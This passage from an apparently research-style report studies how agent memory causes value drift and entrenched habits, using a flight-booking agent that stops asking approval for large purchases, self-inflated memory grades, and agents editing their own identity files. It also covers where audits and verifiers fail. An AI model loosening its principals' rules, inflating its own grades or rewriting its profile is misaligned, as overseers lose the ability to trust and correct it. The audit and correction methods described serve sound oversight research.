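Together, the two studies suggest that a preference can affect an agent where it shouldn't and fail to affect it where it should. These findings are compatible because Dabas and colleagues chose tasks in which drift was likely and the tool's settings closely matched the user's habits, whereas in the allergy example the agent has to connect pollen with a picnic for itself.

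### From a user's preferences to the agent's own

Both studies tested users' preferences. An agent's own recorded preferences might have a similar effect, because the memories that Dabas and colleagues tested worked much like instructions even though they contained none. If the booking agent noted that it had enjoyed a job in which nobody asked for receipts, a memory system could shorten the note to "prefers less paperwork." The agent might then choose looser settings in other work.

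A model's own preferences may have a weaker effect than a user's. Dabas and colleagues suspect that developers reward models in training for adapting to users and rarely penalise them for doing so in the wrong place. If so, models may apply only users' preferences too widely, since developers have much less reason to train a model to satisfy its own.

Researchers could compare the effects of user and agent preferences by storing the same sentence as the user's preference, the agent's, and a stranger's. If all three changed the tool settings equally, it wouldn't matter whose preference it was, and the existing results would apply directly to an agent's own preferences. If the stranger's preference had little effect but the agent's had as much as the user's, the agent would be giving its own preferences the weight it was trained to give the user's.

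## How drift can be measured and audited

An agent's behaviour can change while its profile stays the same, so an audit has to test what the agent does. The auditor also has to choose a baseline. The obvious ones are the agent's early behaviour, its instructions, and a copy of the agent without memory, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same agent.

Suppose the booking agent used to ask before spending more than €500 and now asks only above €800, because the firm raised the limit. Compared with its early behaviour, the agent is less cautious, but it is following its instructions. If it heard about the new limit in a conversation and recorded it only in its notes, a copy without memory might still ask at €500. Comparing the agent with that copy would correctly identify memory as the cause of the change, but would not show that the change was legitimate.

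### What to compare the agent with

| Reference point | What a difference from it shows | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's early behaviour | The agent has changed | Errors present from the start |
| Its current instructions | The agent is breaking a stated rule | Changes that no rule covers |
| A copy without memory | Memory affects what the agent does | Whether the effect is legitimate |

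Early behaviour is a poor reference point for detecting entrenchment. The stability index in *Agent Drift*, for example, uses an agent's first 20 interactions as its baseline. If an airline's website failed during those interactions and the agent avoided the airline from then on, the index would classify a year of avoidance as stable.

The choice also matters when someone tries to undo a change. In *Layered Mutability*, Tallam (2026) tested restoring an agent's original profile while keeping its memories. The agent, running on GPT-4.1 mini, started with a profile that called for careful answers. Tallam replaced it with one that called for quick, decisive answers, let the agent store memories of users who rewarded speed and confidence, and then restored the original profile. GPT-4.1 rated how decisive the agent's answers were on five risky workplace tasks, such as handling a suspicious payment.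 The rating was 2.0 at the start, 7.0 with the new profile and the memories, and 5.4 after the restoration. The share of the shift that remained was (5.4 − 2.0)/(7.0 − 2.0), or 0.68.

An auditor who read only the profile would have thought the agent was back to normal. But the test doesn't show that the temporary profile had a lasting effect. The memories recorded that users wanted quick answers, and an agent that had kept the careful profile throughout might have responded to those memories in the same way, but Tallam didn't test one. If the users did prefer speed, part of the shift could be legitimate learning.

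In a second test, with GPT-4o mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, Tallam measured the embedding distance between each agent's answers and the original agent's answers. For GPT-4o mini, the average distance was 0.196 with the new profile and a memory, and 0.149 after the restoration. Nothing in the restored agent's prompt seems to have come from the temporary profile, since the memory consisted of 50 technical questions and answers that Tallam had written in advance. The remaining distance may therefore come from the 50 short entries making the answers shorter, rather than from a lasting effect of the profile. The answers averaged 1,580 characters originally and 575 after the restoration.

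Tallam also compared each of the original agent's answers with itself, which guarantees a distance of zero. Two separate answers from an unchanged agent would normally differ, so some of the 0.149 distance may be ordinary variation. Tallam acknowledges that the test can't distinguish a lasting effect from a reaction to a different prompt. A better comparison would include repeated answers from the original agent and answers from a copy with neutral memories of the same length and style.

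### Separating drift from justified change

Even with a good reference point, an auditor has to tell drift from a change that the agent had reason to make. In *BeliefShift*, Myakala, Agrawal and Manche (2026) tried to measure this difference by building 2,400 histories of conversations between a user and a model, each with 10 to 50 sessions. In some sessions, the user changed their mind because of new evidence. In others, the user had no new evidence, but the model had a chance to nudge them towards another view. After each session, the model estimated the user's views on scales from −1 to 1, and human annotators supplied the correct values.

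The study is about how models follow a user's beliefs, so it can't show whether an agent's own values drift. But separating sessions with evidence from those without it would be useful for studying both.

Myakala and colleagues measured revision accuracy in sessions with evidence. They divided the model's error by the size of the true change and subtracted the result from 1. If a user's view moves from 0.8 to 0.2 and the model's estimate is 0.35, the error is 0.15 and the true change is 0.6, so the score is 0.75. A model that still estimates 0.8 scores 0. For sessions without evidence, they calculated a separate score for resistance to drift.

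When the models could retrieve earlier sessions, GPT-4o scored 0.83 for revision and 0.61 for resistance, Gemini 1.5 Pro 0.79 and 0.74, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.74 and 0.81. Myakala and colleagues conclude that models that personalise strongly are poor at resisting drift, while steadier models miss real changes.

The trade-off is clear only among these three. The other four models had lower revision scores than any of them, and none scored above 0.69 for resistance. Llama 3 8B did poorly on both, scoring just 0.55 and 0.57. Across all seven models, the two scores tend to rise together, with a correlation of about 0.5, so a better model might do well on both. All seven models date from 2024.

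The formula for resistance is also flawed because it can penalise accurate tracking, which may have created part of the apparent trade-off. Resistance is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the change in the model's estimate and the change in the annotators' values. A model that exactly follows a slight change recorded by the annotators therefore scores close to 0. If the user's view stays the same, the annotators' change is zero and the model gets a perfect score however far its estimate moves.

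A third measure, the evidence sensitivity index, avoids this problem. It is the share of sessions with evidence in which the model's estimate moved by more than 0.15, minus the same share for sessions without evidence. A model that always updates or never updates scores 0. With retrieval, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.63 and GPT-4o scored 0.42.

An auditor could apply the same subtraction to an agent's conduct. For the booking agent, the auditor would count how often its behaviour changed after a good reason, such as a new spending limit, and how often it changed without one. The auditor should report both rates as well as the difference, because an agent with rates of 90% and 40% gets the same score as one with rates of 50% and 0%, even though the first changes without good reason far more often.

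### Measuring a change in conduct

The most direct way to measure the effect of memory is to repeat the same tasks with memory on and off, as in the trigger-probe tests of office assistants. Dabas and colleagues did this for tool settings. For each task, they listed the settings that mattered and used fixed rules to check which ones became worse than the agent's choices without memory. Each trial's score was the fraction of these settings that got worse (0.25 for one of four), and they averaged the scores over several trials. Fixed rules avoid the false alarms of a language-model judge, but they work only if the auditor can define a bad choice in advance.

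With a small set of test cases, chance variation can easily look like drift. Suppose the booking agent asks for approval in 90% of test cases at first and 80% a year later. With 40 separate cases each time, the standard error of the difference is √(0.9 × 0.1/40 + 0.8 × 0.2/40), or 7.9 percentage points, so chance could well explain the drop. With 400 cases each time, the standard error is 2.5 points, and chance is an unlikely explanation.

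Detecting rare failures also requires large samples. *MEMOIR* reports that auditors found no loss of information in 100 merged memories, but at 95% confidence this rules out only loss rates above 2.95%. Similarly, a booking agent that asks for approval in all 100 test cases may still fail to ask up to about 3% of the time.

Comparing stored texts takes much less computation than running probes. Lam and colleagues propose measuring the distance between the current memory and an unaltered log, which could reveal that summaries no longer match the original record. But a small distance doesn't guarantee that the meaning is intact. "Ask before large purchases" and "don't ask before large purchases" share almost all their words, and an embedding model may place them close together. Rewriting a whole memory in a different style would also produce a large distance, even if none of its rules changed.

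A behavioural signature is an attempt to describe all of an agent's conduct at once. Menon (2026; not the Menon who led the trading tests), in *Persistent Identity in AI Agents*, defines it as P(r | x, A, t), the probability that agent A gives response r to input x at time t. The agent keeps its identity if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its earlier and later signatures stays below a chosen threshold.

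For a single choice, if the booking agent's chance of asking falls from 95% to 80%, the divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.80) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.20), or 0.094. If the chance rises from 95% to 99%, the divergence is 0.041. A signature therefore also shows a change when the agent becomes more cautious, so the auditor has to look at the answers to find out which way the agent moved.

Nobody can measure an agent's response to every possible input, so Menon proposes a fixed set of probes. A program would turn the answers into a short code, called a hash, and count the positions at which it differs from the original hash. Menon hasn't tested this. Changing one letter scrambles an ordinary hash, so the test would report drift whenever the agent reworded an answer. The test would need a hashing method that gives similar answers similar hashes.

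The index in *Agent Drift* combines twelve measures, each scaled so that 1 means perfect stability. Response consistency accounts for 30% of the total, tool use for 25%, coordination between agents for 25%, and behavioural boundaries for 20%. The index signals drift when the total stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

All the paper's figures for this index are simulated projections, including a fall in task success from 87.3% to 50.6% among drifting agents.

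The weights could also hide the changes that matter most. How often people have to step in is one of three equally weighted measures of behavioural boundaries, so its weight in the total is only 0.20/3, or 0.067. If this measure fell from 1 to 0 and everything else stayed perfect, the index would still be 0.93, which would not trigger an alarm. For value drift, it would be safer to report a few important behaviours separately, such as asking before large purchases.

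### Tracing a change to a memory

After finding a change, an auditor looks for the memories that caused it. In leave-one-out attribution, a program removes one retrieved memory, runs the task again and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, that memory probably influenced the original answer.

*MEMOIR* compares this leave-one-out method with a faster one that counts the words a memory shares with the answer. On 1,905 questions about long conversations, the leave-one-out scores had a correlation of 0.49 with whether the agent had retrieved the evidence it needed, compared with 0.45 for word overlap. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the leave-one-out method took ten times as long, at 67 milliseconds per question.

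These correlations provide little evidence about drift. For each question, the researchers averaged the scores of all the retrieved memories, so the test doesn't show whether the method identifies the right one. The test also measures success at finding facts, but a memory that makes an agent less cautious may share no words with the resulting action.

Leave-one-out attribution can also miss the cause of an entrenched habit, because the agent has many records of it. If the booking agent retrieves four memories of purchases that went well without approval, removing any one of them leaves three that support the same behaviour, and the agent may act as before. Each memory would appear harmless, although the four together caused the behaviour. An auditor would have to remove whole groups of memories, such as the first record of an unapproved purchase and every later record that the agent wrote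 with that one in its prompt.

Replaying tasks also takes many runs, because each suspect memory needs its own replay. In *DriftGuard*, Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) repeated each replay three times to reduce the effect of chance.

### What an agent's files preserve

An auditor can replay an old decision only if the necessary records still exist. Gruber and Hilgert (2026), in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems*, examined the traces OpenClaw leaves on a computer. They installed it on a virtual machine, copied the disk before and after each action, and compared the copies.

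Transcripts of past sessions were the richest source. They contain the messages, the agent's tool calls with their inputs and results, and any model changes. When someone deletes a session, OpenClaw renames the transcript instead of erasing it. The disk also holds daily memory notes, the current identity files and older versions of the main settings file.

Such records could settle part of the Rathbun case. When an OpenClaw agent edits a file with its own tools, the transcript includes the edit. With complete transcripts, an investigator could identify the agent's changes to SOUL.md. A line with no matching edit would probably have come from the operator or the default file. The investigator could also check whether the agent's behaviour changed when the operator switched models.

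The most important missing record is the exact prompt. OpenClaw builds a new prompt for each call from the instructions, identity files, memory and recent conversation, but doesn't store it. It sometimes keeps a list of the files it loaded, but the list may describe only the latest state. It also deletes its runtime logs after 24 hours, and some model providers supply only a summary of the model's reasoning. If a person edits a memory file directly, the transcript doesn't record the change.

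An agent can behave differently on a second run even when the auditor has the complete prompt. Gruber and Hilgert kept everything they could control the same and still got different results. For example, when they asked for a reminder, the agent sometimes created a scheduled job and sometimes edited a file of periodic tasks. An auditor therefore has to replay a decision many times and compare how often each action occurs.

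If an agent ranks its memories by score, the auditor would also need to know which memories the program retrieved for each decision, what scores they had then, and which new records the agent wrote afterwards. Regular snapshots of the whole memory, like the profile snapshots in *MicroVerse*, would capture the scores but not the retrievals.

### Can another model check the scores?

Complete records would show a memory's score, but not whether that score was right. An auditor could try to check the scores by having a stronger model, or one from another company, grade the memories again. Asadolahi and colleagues tested several such verifiers on 300 factual answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had written and graded itself. The correlation between Haiku's own grades and the truth was only 0.22.

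They compared each verifier's verdicts with the truth, and its errors with Haiku's grading errors. They then used each verifier to lower suspicious grades and measured again how well the grades correlated with the truth.

| Verifier | Verdicts and truth | Its errors and Haiku's | Grades and truth after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku, answering several times | 0.10 | −0.03 | 0.28 |
| Haiku, as a hostile judge | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.25 |
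| GPT-5.4-nano | −0.04 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Average of the three GPT models | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Check against retrieved evidence | 0.76 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini tended to make the same mistakes as Haiku, although a different company trained them. GPT-5.4-nano, the smallest of the three, mostly didn't share Haiku's errors, but its verdicts were almost unrelated to the truth, and using it made the grades worse.

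The errors would be somewhat correlated even without shared blind spots, because both are measured against the same true values. By a rough calculation, a verifier that tossed a coin would have a correlation of about 0.1 here. This would explain nearly all of the smallest model's 0.11, but not the correlations above 0.3.

Combining the judges didn't help, since the errors of the two stronger ones had a correlation of 0.69. When all three judges agreed, they were right only 21% of the time. Even when Asadolahi and colleagues used the correct answers to fit a weighted combination, its correlation with the truth was only 0.42.

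Checking the answers against retrieved evidence worked far better. The check lowered 123 of Haiku's 144 passing grades but none of the 15 that belonged to right answers, so the share of passing answers that were right rose from 10% to 71%. Lowering 123 grades at random would have lowered about 13 of those 15.

Fifteen right answers is a small number, and factual questions are ideal for this method because the answer is often written down somewhere. The test also doesn't rule out that a newer model could check another's grades. But an auditor could find out with a modest sample. Asadolahi and colleagues chose a verifier using two batches of 100 answers and tried it on the third. Each time they did this, they picked the evidence check, and it gave the largest improvement.

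### Why a verifier must make different mistakes

Suppose three judges each pass 40% of wrong answers. If their mistakes are independent, all three will pass a given wrong answer 6.4% of the time (0.4³). If they all pass the same wrong answers, that figure rises to 40%, and the second and third judges catch no errors that the first one missed.

The same reasoning applies when a verifier adjusts a score instead of voting on it. Let U be a memory's true worth, Q its stored score and V the verifier's score. The stored score's error is b = Q − U, which is the inflation from before, and the verifier's error is v = V − U. A correction moves the stored score part of the way towards the verifier's:

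Q′ = (1 − α)Q + αV

where α is a number between 0 and 1. Subtracting U from both sides shows that the new error is a mixture of the old ones:

b′ = (1 − α)b + αv

Now split the verifier's error into a part that follows the agent's error and a part that doesn't, v = βb + n, where n has no correlation with b. If β is 1, the verifier overrates a memory by as much as the agent does, on average. If β is 0, its errors have nothing to do with the agent's. Substituting this into the previous line gives

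b′ = (1 − α(1 − β))b + αn

When β = 1, the first part equals b for any α, so the correction removes none of the original error and adds some of the verifier's noise. When β = 0, the first part shrinks to (1 − α)b, so the correction helps unless α is so large that the added noise outweighs the reduction in error.

The variance of the errors shows how much a verifier can achieve. This is the right quantity for a ranking, because adding the same amount to every score wouldn't change the order. If Var(b) and Var(n) are the variances of b and n, the best choice of α removes

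(1 − β)²Var(b)² / ((1 − β)²Var(b) + Var(n))

For example, suppose Var(b) = 1 and Var(n) = 0.5. A verifier with β = 0 can remove 1/1.5, or 67%, of the variance. A verifier with β = 0.8 can remove 0.04/0.54, or 7%, and one with β = 1 can remove none.

Asadolahi and colleagues call independent errors a necessary condition for correcting inflated scores. Their formula supports a weaker claim, because any β below 1 allows some improvement. A verifier with a negative β, whose errors run in the opposite direction, would do better than an independent one. But a verifier with a high β helps so little in practice that independence is a sensible goal.

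A verifier can best check an agent's scores using evidence that the agent didn't use when it graded itself. For an agent that books a firm's flights, this could be the firm's card statement or a confirmation from the airline. A second model that reads only the agent's account of a booking may well believe the same false claims as the agent.

An agent's likes and dislikes can't be compared with a true worth, so a verifier could check whether the agent applied its rating guide consistently, but not whether it ought to like a task. An audit of preferences therefore has to examine how the ratings affect later behaviour.

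### A proposed audit

An experiment could combine the planted memories and shuffled ratings suggested earlier. Researchers would create many copies of the booking agent and give them the same long series of tasks. Two fare websites, A and B, would be equally good, with the same successes and failures built into the series for every copy. The instruction to ask before large purchases would stay in the prompt throughout, and the agents couldn't edit their profiles. Half the copies would start with a planted memory of a good experience with A, and the other half with the same memory about B.

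The researchers would divide each half among four arms, which differ only in how they treat the scores.

| Arm | What happens to the scores |
|---|---|
| Self-assigned | The agent rates its memories, and the program uses the ratings for retrieval |
| Shuffled | The agent rates its memories, but the program swaps the ratings among them |
| Constant | Every memory gets the same rating |
| None | The agent sees no ratings, and the program ranks memories without them |

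The constant arm is there because a visible rating may affect how much the agent trusts a memory. A constant rating doesn't change how the program ranks a given store, so any difference between this arm and the arm without scores would have to start with the agent seeing a number.

Two details of the Generative Agents design could spoil the comparison. Its formula divides by the difference between the highest and lowest ratings, which is zero if all ratings are the same, so the program would have to set the importance term to zero in that case. Its agents also reflect when their ratings add up to a threshold, so agents with higher ratings would reflect more often. The agents in all four arms should instead reflect on a fixed schedule.

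After every 50 tasks, the researchers would freeze each copy's memory and give the copy the same probes, without adding its answers to the memory. Some probes would ask it to choose between the two websites. Others would involve purchases above the spending limit, including kinds the agent had never made, such as renewing a software licence.

The website probes would measure entrenchment. Half the copies would start with a memory of A and half with a memory of B, and the gap is the percentage of the first half that choose A minus the percentage of the second half that do. In the toy model of habit with proportional recall, one extra point at the start produces average shares of two-thirds and one-third, so the gap would stay at about 33 percentage points indefinitely. The gap would close if something pulls the agents back. Later in the series, the researchers would make A fail more often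 for every copy. Copies without an entrenched preference would then move to B, whichever memory they started with.

The purchase probes would measure value drift by how much the copies' rate of asking for approval had changed since the start. At some point, the firm would raise the spending limit. The researchers would then judge the copies by the new limit, so an agent would not count as having drifted if it stopped asking about purchases that no longer needed approval.

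| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The website gap lasts with self-assigned scores but closes in the other arms | The agent's scores entrench an early preference |
| The website gap lasts equally in all four arms | The stored text entrenches it without help from the scores |
| Copies ask for approval less often in all four arms, to the same degree | Experience causes value drift, but the scores don't |
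| Copies ask less often with self-assigned scores than in the other arms | The agent's scores contribute to value drift |
| The constant arm differs from the arm without scores | Seeing a score changes how the agent uses a memory |

Value drift can occur without entrenchment, as it would if every copy gradually stopped asking for approval regardless of which website it started with. A preference can also become entrenched without value drift, as it would if all the copies kept asking for approval but the difference in their website preferences persisted.

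A difference between the self-assigned and shuffled arms would not by itself show value drift, because shuffled scores can make useful memories harder to retrieve, and those agents might behave differently just because they do their work worse. The self-assigned arm should also differ from the constant arm, where scoring doesn't cause this problem. The researchers would have to look at individual copies as well as averages, because an average would hide drift in which half of the copies became more cautious and the other half less.

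The toy model gives a rough estimate of how many copies the experiment needs. Among copies that start with an extra point for A, the final share of bookings on A has a standard deviation of about 0.24. Ten copies in each half of an arm would be enough to detect the full gap of 33 points. For a difference half that size between two arms to be three times its standard error, each half of each arm would need 4 × (3 × 0.236/0.167)², or 72, copies. The whole experiment would then need 576 copies, each with hundreds of tasks.

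Researchers could use the same four arms to test ratings of how much an agent liked an experience, because the website gap doesn't depend on either site being the right choice.

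## Ways to correct the loop, and what they cost

When an audit traces a change in behaviour to one memory, someone can delete that memory, but the write-back loop keeps running and may soon produce a similar one. A lasting remedy has to change how the agent retrieves, scores or rewrites its memories, or what it may write in its identity profile. Researchers have tested remedies for retrieval and scoring, but only on tasks with right answers. Remedies for rewriting and identity are mostly still proposals.

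### Crediting memories after use

In the Generative Agents design, the model rates a memory before anyone knows whether it will be useful. In *MEMOIR*, a memory gains importance only after the agent has used it. After each answer, the program updates the importance w of every memory it retrieved:

w ← min(1, w + 0.30 × τ × d)

Here τ is the share of the memory's words that also appear in the answer, and d is 1/(rank + 1), so memories lower in the results gain less. If a memory has rank 1 and half of its words appear in the answer, its importance rises by 0.30 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.075. Starting from zero, it would reach the maximum of 1 after 14 such uses.

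A large overlap suggests that the memory influenced the answer, but not that the answer was right. If the agent copies a mistake from a memory, that memory gains importance too. One version therefore increases a memory's importance only if the model gave the tokens of its answer an average probability of at least 0.80. This filters out guesses, but a model can be confidently wrong, which *MEMOIR* lists among its limitations.

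The update also favours memories that the agent already recalls, since a memory that never comes up can't earn any credit. To offset this, the program adds a bonus to each memory's retrieval score:

bonus = 0.05 × √(ln(1 + t)/(1 + n))

where t is the number of questions so far and n is the number of times the program has retrieved the memory. After 200 questions, a memory that has never come up gets a bonus of 0.115, and one that has come up nine times gets 0.036.

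The researchers tested the method on 1,905 questions about ten long conversations. They measured evidence recall, or what share of the memories needed for an answer appeared among the top five results. Without any credit for past use, recall was 58.82%.

| Version | Gain in evidence recall (points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Credit for use, no bonus | 0.42 | −0.12 to 0.96 |
| Credit and bonus | 1.13 | 0.21 to 2.05 |
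| Credit, bonus and confidence check | 1.50 | 0.41 to 2.59 |
| Credit and bonus, with correct answers supplied | 1.84 | 0.52 to 3.16 |

The gain without the bonus was not statistically significant. The bonus seems to add 0.71 points, but the researchers didn't test that difference directly, and the fact that only one interval includes zero doesn't establish it. The gains are small compared with the complete system's 11.92-point lead over plain cosine similarity, most of which must come from other parts, such as keyword matching. The gains were larger on questions that require several memories, where the version with the confidence check gained 7.17 points.

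The bonus may be too small to outweigh the importance a memory has built up. Leaving out some smaller terms, a memory's retrieval score is its similarity × (1 + w), plus the bonus, so full importance (w = 1) doubles the effect of similarity. If two memories both have a similarity of 0.6, but one has been retrieved nine times and the other never, then after 200 questions the neglected memory's bonus is larger by 0.079. That offsets an importance gap of 0.079/0.6, or about 0.13, but two uses like the one above create a gap of 0.15. If the memory retrieved nine times had reached full importance, it would take more than 10⁶² questions for the bonus to close the gap.

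The program retrieves the five highest-scoring memories, so a neglected memory only has to outscore the fifth to be retrieved. One entrenched memory can't prevent this, but five could, and a booking agent with dozens of records of smooth purchases made without approval would easily have five.

A memory's importance also never falls. The researchers tried three ways of weakening credit, such as letting it fade with age, and each lowered scores by 4.60 to 5.92 points on questions that require several memories. Some memories go unused for a long time before they are needed, and fading credit makes them harder to retrieve. But when credit is kept at full strength, a memory stays important after it has stopped being useful.

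To handle outdated facts, the program can instead retire a memory when a newer one contradicts it. At least two of three judgements by a language model must favour retiring the memory, and the program keeps it so that someone can restore it. In a preliminary test, 24 retirements prevented 68 of 82 retrievals of outdated memories. But this doesn't work if the old memory keeps the agent from recording a newer one that contradicts it. For example, a booking agent that avoids an airline because its website once failed will never record that the website works again.

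### Lowering suspicious grades

Asadolahi and colleagues used a method called LUCID to correct the grades their database agent gave its own queries. LUCID changes a pass to a fail if the query causes an error, times out, or gives different results when run twice. It does the same if the result is empty although the question expects an answer, or if the query contains a name or similar value that isn't in the question. Such a value suggests that the agent copied it from a memory of another task.

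These checks don't need the correct answer or another call to a language model. They rely mostly on what happens when the query runs, so they should make different mistakes from the agent, which a verifier must do to be useful. LUCID also doesn't change the text of the memory, and the agent can still use a failed query as an example of what to avoid.

On average over two runs, LUCID raised accuracy from 54.0% to 56.9%. Accuracy without memory was 52.4%, so LUCID increased the benefit of memory from 1.6 points to 4.5. The gains in the two runs were 1.9 and 3.9 points, both statistically significant. Two runs are too few to show how much the benefit depends on the order of the tasks.

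A flag can also do harm, because it may lower the grade of a good memory. Let ρ be the precision of the flags, meaning the share of flagged memories that really are wrong. If lowering a wrong memory's grade brings an average gain g, and lowering a good one's causes an average loss h, flagging helps when ρg is greater than (1 − ρ)h, or

ρ > h/(g + h)

If the gain from a correct flag, g, equals the loss from a mistaken one, h, flagging helps overall only when more than half of the flags are right. Asadolahi and colleagues used this threshold and measured a precision of 0.90 over 649 flags, although only about 46% of all the memories were wrong. They didn't measure g and h separately, but at that precision flagging helps overall as long as h is less than nine times g.

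The checks miss many wrong memories, since a query can run without trouble and still answer the wrong question. But catching even a modest share of them can have a lasting effect, because wrong memories lead to further errors. In the earlier calculation for this agent, the share of trusted memories that are wrong settled at about 45%. If the checks caught 30% of the wrong answers the agent had passed, with a precision of 0.90, that share would settle at about 32%.

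Other kinds of work offer similar checks. Asadolahi and colleagues suggest testing whether code compiles, whether a cited source exists and supports the claim, and whether the units in a calculation agree. Some checks don't transfer. An agent can safely repeat a database query to see whether it gets the same result, but it can't do that with a ticket purchase. An agent may also need access to outside evidence. In MemEvoBench, a tool for correcting memories helped far more on questions, where agents could also search the web, than on tasks where they couldn't.

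More importantly, these checks detect only failed work, so they would all pass a purchase that the booking agent made without approval.

### What could check a preference

The checks that Asadolahi and colleagues list don't cover preferences, which have no right answer, but a program can still check some of a preference's properties.

A program could check the source of a stored preference by searching the original records for the statement or event behind it. If the agent has noted that the firm dislikes approval requests and nobody at the firm ever said so, the program would lower the note's score. This resembles LUCID's check for values that don't appear in the question. The search would catch preferences that the agent invented or exaggerated, but not one that a user expressed about something else, such as a request to stop asking about hotel breakfasts.

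The program can also check whether a preference conflicts with a written rule. If the agent gives high ratings to purchases that broke the spending limit, the program can lower those ratings without deciding what the agent ought to like. This check misses preferences that no rule covers, such as a growing attachment to one website.

A program could test an agent's consistency by offering it the same choice several times, with the options in a different order, and flagging any preference that changes. This would expose random answers but not an entrenched preference, because the agent retrieves the same memories each time.

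Forced trials would probably work better for entrenched habits. The program could make the booking agent use its less favoured website for one booking in ten, then compare prices and failures. Unlike the bonus in *MEMOIR*, this guarantees new evidence about an option the agent avoids. If the less favoured website costs €5 more per booking, the trials add an average of 50 cents per booking. Such trials are too risky for testing whether the agent should ask before large purchases, because a single bad outcome could cost far more than the information is worth.

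All these checks would have to meet the same precision condition, and for preferences a person has to decide which flags are correct. Suppose the firm reviews 50 flagged preferences and finds that 45 are unwanted. The measured precision is 90%, but the sample is so small that the true figure could be from about 78% to 97%. At 78%, flagging would still help if a mistaken flag did less than about three and a half times as much harm as a correct flag did good.

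### Keeping an unaltered log

When an agent keeps rewriting its notes, the text of a memory can change as well as its score. In an example from Lam and colleagues, a mild taste for spicy food grows stronger with each rewrite. Every version looks like a passable summary of the one before, so a check that compared only neighbouring versions might miss the change. It becomes obvious only when a version is compared with the user's original words.

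Under a proposal called Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM), the agent works from notes that it can revise, while a separate log stores every original observation and accepts additions but no changes. At intervals, the program compares the notes with the log and corrects them, a step called reconciliation. Before storing a new note, the program also checks it against a list of protected facts and rejects it if they conflict.

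Nobody seems to have tested SSGM as a whole. Lam and colleagues support it with their theorem on accumulated error and leave testing their hypotheses to future experiments. The theorem assumes that each reconciliation leaves only a small error. But a language model would probably do the reconciling, and it might exaggerate the user's taste as the earlier rewrites did.

Experiments by Zhang and colleagues support keeping originals, since GPT-5.4 solved far more puzzles with the original solutions than with lessons it kept rewriting. In a simulation of household chores, success rates were 17 to 38 points lower with lessons that a model updated in batches than with lessons it wrote from all the records at once. A program should therefore probably rebuild the notes from the log instead of patching them.

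Each rebuild requires more reading as the log grows. If an agent adds 10,000 records and rebuilds its notes after every 100, it reads 100 records the first time, 200 the second, and 10,000 the last. The total is 505,000 readings, about fifty times as many as if it read each record once. Zhang and colleagues accept that agents can't rely on raw records forever, because the records grow without limit and are hard to combine into general skills. If nobody could alter the log, users also couldn't have their personal information deleted.

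An easier precaution is to keep separate notes for each kind of work. Zhang and colleagues had a model learn from a series of 15 science tasks. When it kept one set of notes for all the tasks, overgeneralised entries accumulated about five times as fast as when it wrote separate notes for each task. The drawback of separate notes is that a lesson from one kind of work can't help with another.

A program can also check each rewrite before accepting it. In *MEMOIR*, three prompts to a language model test whether a merged memory has kept every detail of the originals. The program also requires the merged text to be shorter and to share enough of its wording with the originals. Auditors found no losses in 100 merges that passed, and losses in 18 of 100 unchecked merges. But on the conversations tested, the checked merges shrank the memory by only 1.42%. A more aggressive version, which also deleted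 memories, shrank it by 7.15%, but 385 of its 615 operations lost information, according to the audit.

Neither a log nor careful merging helps when the original record is accurate but the agent learns the wrong lesson from it. For example, reconciliation would keep intact the customer-service agent's record of the refund that earned a high rating.

SSGM's check for contradictions could miss the same problem. Suppose the booking agent's protected facts include the rule to ask before spending more than €500. The check should reject a note that the agent needn't ask. But it would accept a note that bookings go faster without asking, which doesn't contradict the rule but might well make the agent ask less often. It would also reject a note that the firm has raised the limit to €800, even if that were true, because the note conflicts with the stored rule. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that strict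 checks could stop an agent from learning about real changes, and that telling drift from a valid update is still an unsolved problem. They also expect the checks to slow the agent down, and suggest running some in the background.

### Who may edit the identity profile

If an agent can't edit its identity profile, it can't loosen the rules written there. Blocking edits in code is more reliable than prohibiting them in the profile. The prohibition in *Is this machine playing?* is also confusing, because the same profile includes an instruction for the agent to update its files.

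In Tallam's first experiment, replacing the careful profile with the decisive one raised the agent's decisiveness rating by the same amount with or without stored memories. An agent that could edit its profile this way could therefore change its conduct at once. But locking the profile blocks only one route to drift, because the memories kept the agent's answers fairly decisive even after Tallam restored the original profile.

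There is no direct evidence of how much locking an agent's profile helps. Wilson and colleagues locked the profiles of all their agents, so they could not compare them with agents that edit their own, which they leave to future work.

Locking the profile also blocks legitimate changes. If the firm raises its spending limit and nobody updates the profile, the booking agent will keep asking for approval it no longer needs. Locking is worse when the profile was flawed from the start. For example, if MJ Rathbun's operator originally wrote a combative file, a lock would have preserved the problem, and an audit against that file would have shown no drift.

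One compromise is to let agents propose changes and have people approve them. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, applies this to personas that several agents share. Each agent works from its own copy of the persona, which it can edit freely, but only a person can add the changes to the shared version. This lets useful changes reach every agent and keeps harmful ones from spreading, though an agent that makes a harmful change to its own copy can still drift. To prevent this, a firm would have to review changes to the individual copies too. If 100 agents each proposed one change a week and each review took ten minutes, reviewing would take almost 17 hours a week.

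*Persona-Execution Separation* (2026) reduces this work by dividing the profile into a core, which changes only through a formal process, and a surface layer, which can change freely. The core contains the agent's name, the limits of its role and the procedures it must follow. The surface layer contains its instructions, tone and description of itself.

It is hard to decide what belongs in the core. A request for short, decisive answers with few caveats can affect more than tone. In Tallam's experiment, a change of this kind made the agent's advice on suspicious payments and security updates less thorough and less open about uncertainty. The surface layer in *Persona-Execution Separation* also includes instructions, so if the booking agent's rule about large purchases were stored there, the agent could change it without review.

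The precision condition for LUCID suggests that a firm can let an agent make a certain kind of edit without review if the share of good edits is greater than h/(g + h), where g is here the average benefit of a good edit and h the average harm of a bad one. If a bad edit to an email greeting does as much harm as a good one brings benefit, more than half of the edits have to be good. If the harm is 20 times the benefit, as it might be for the purchasing rule, more than 95% have to be good. Few firms would have enough evidence to be confident of that, so most should review such edits.

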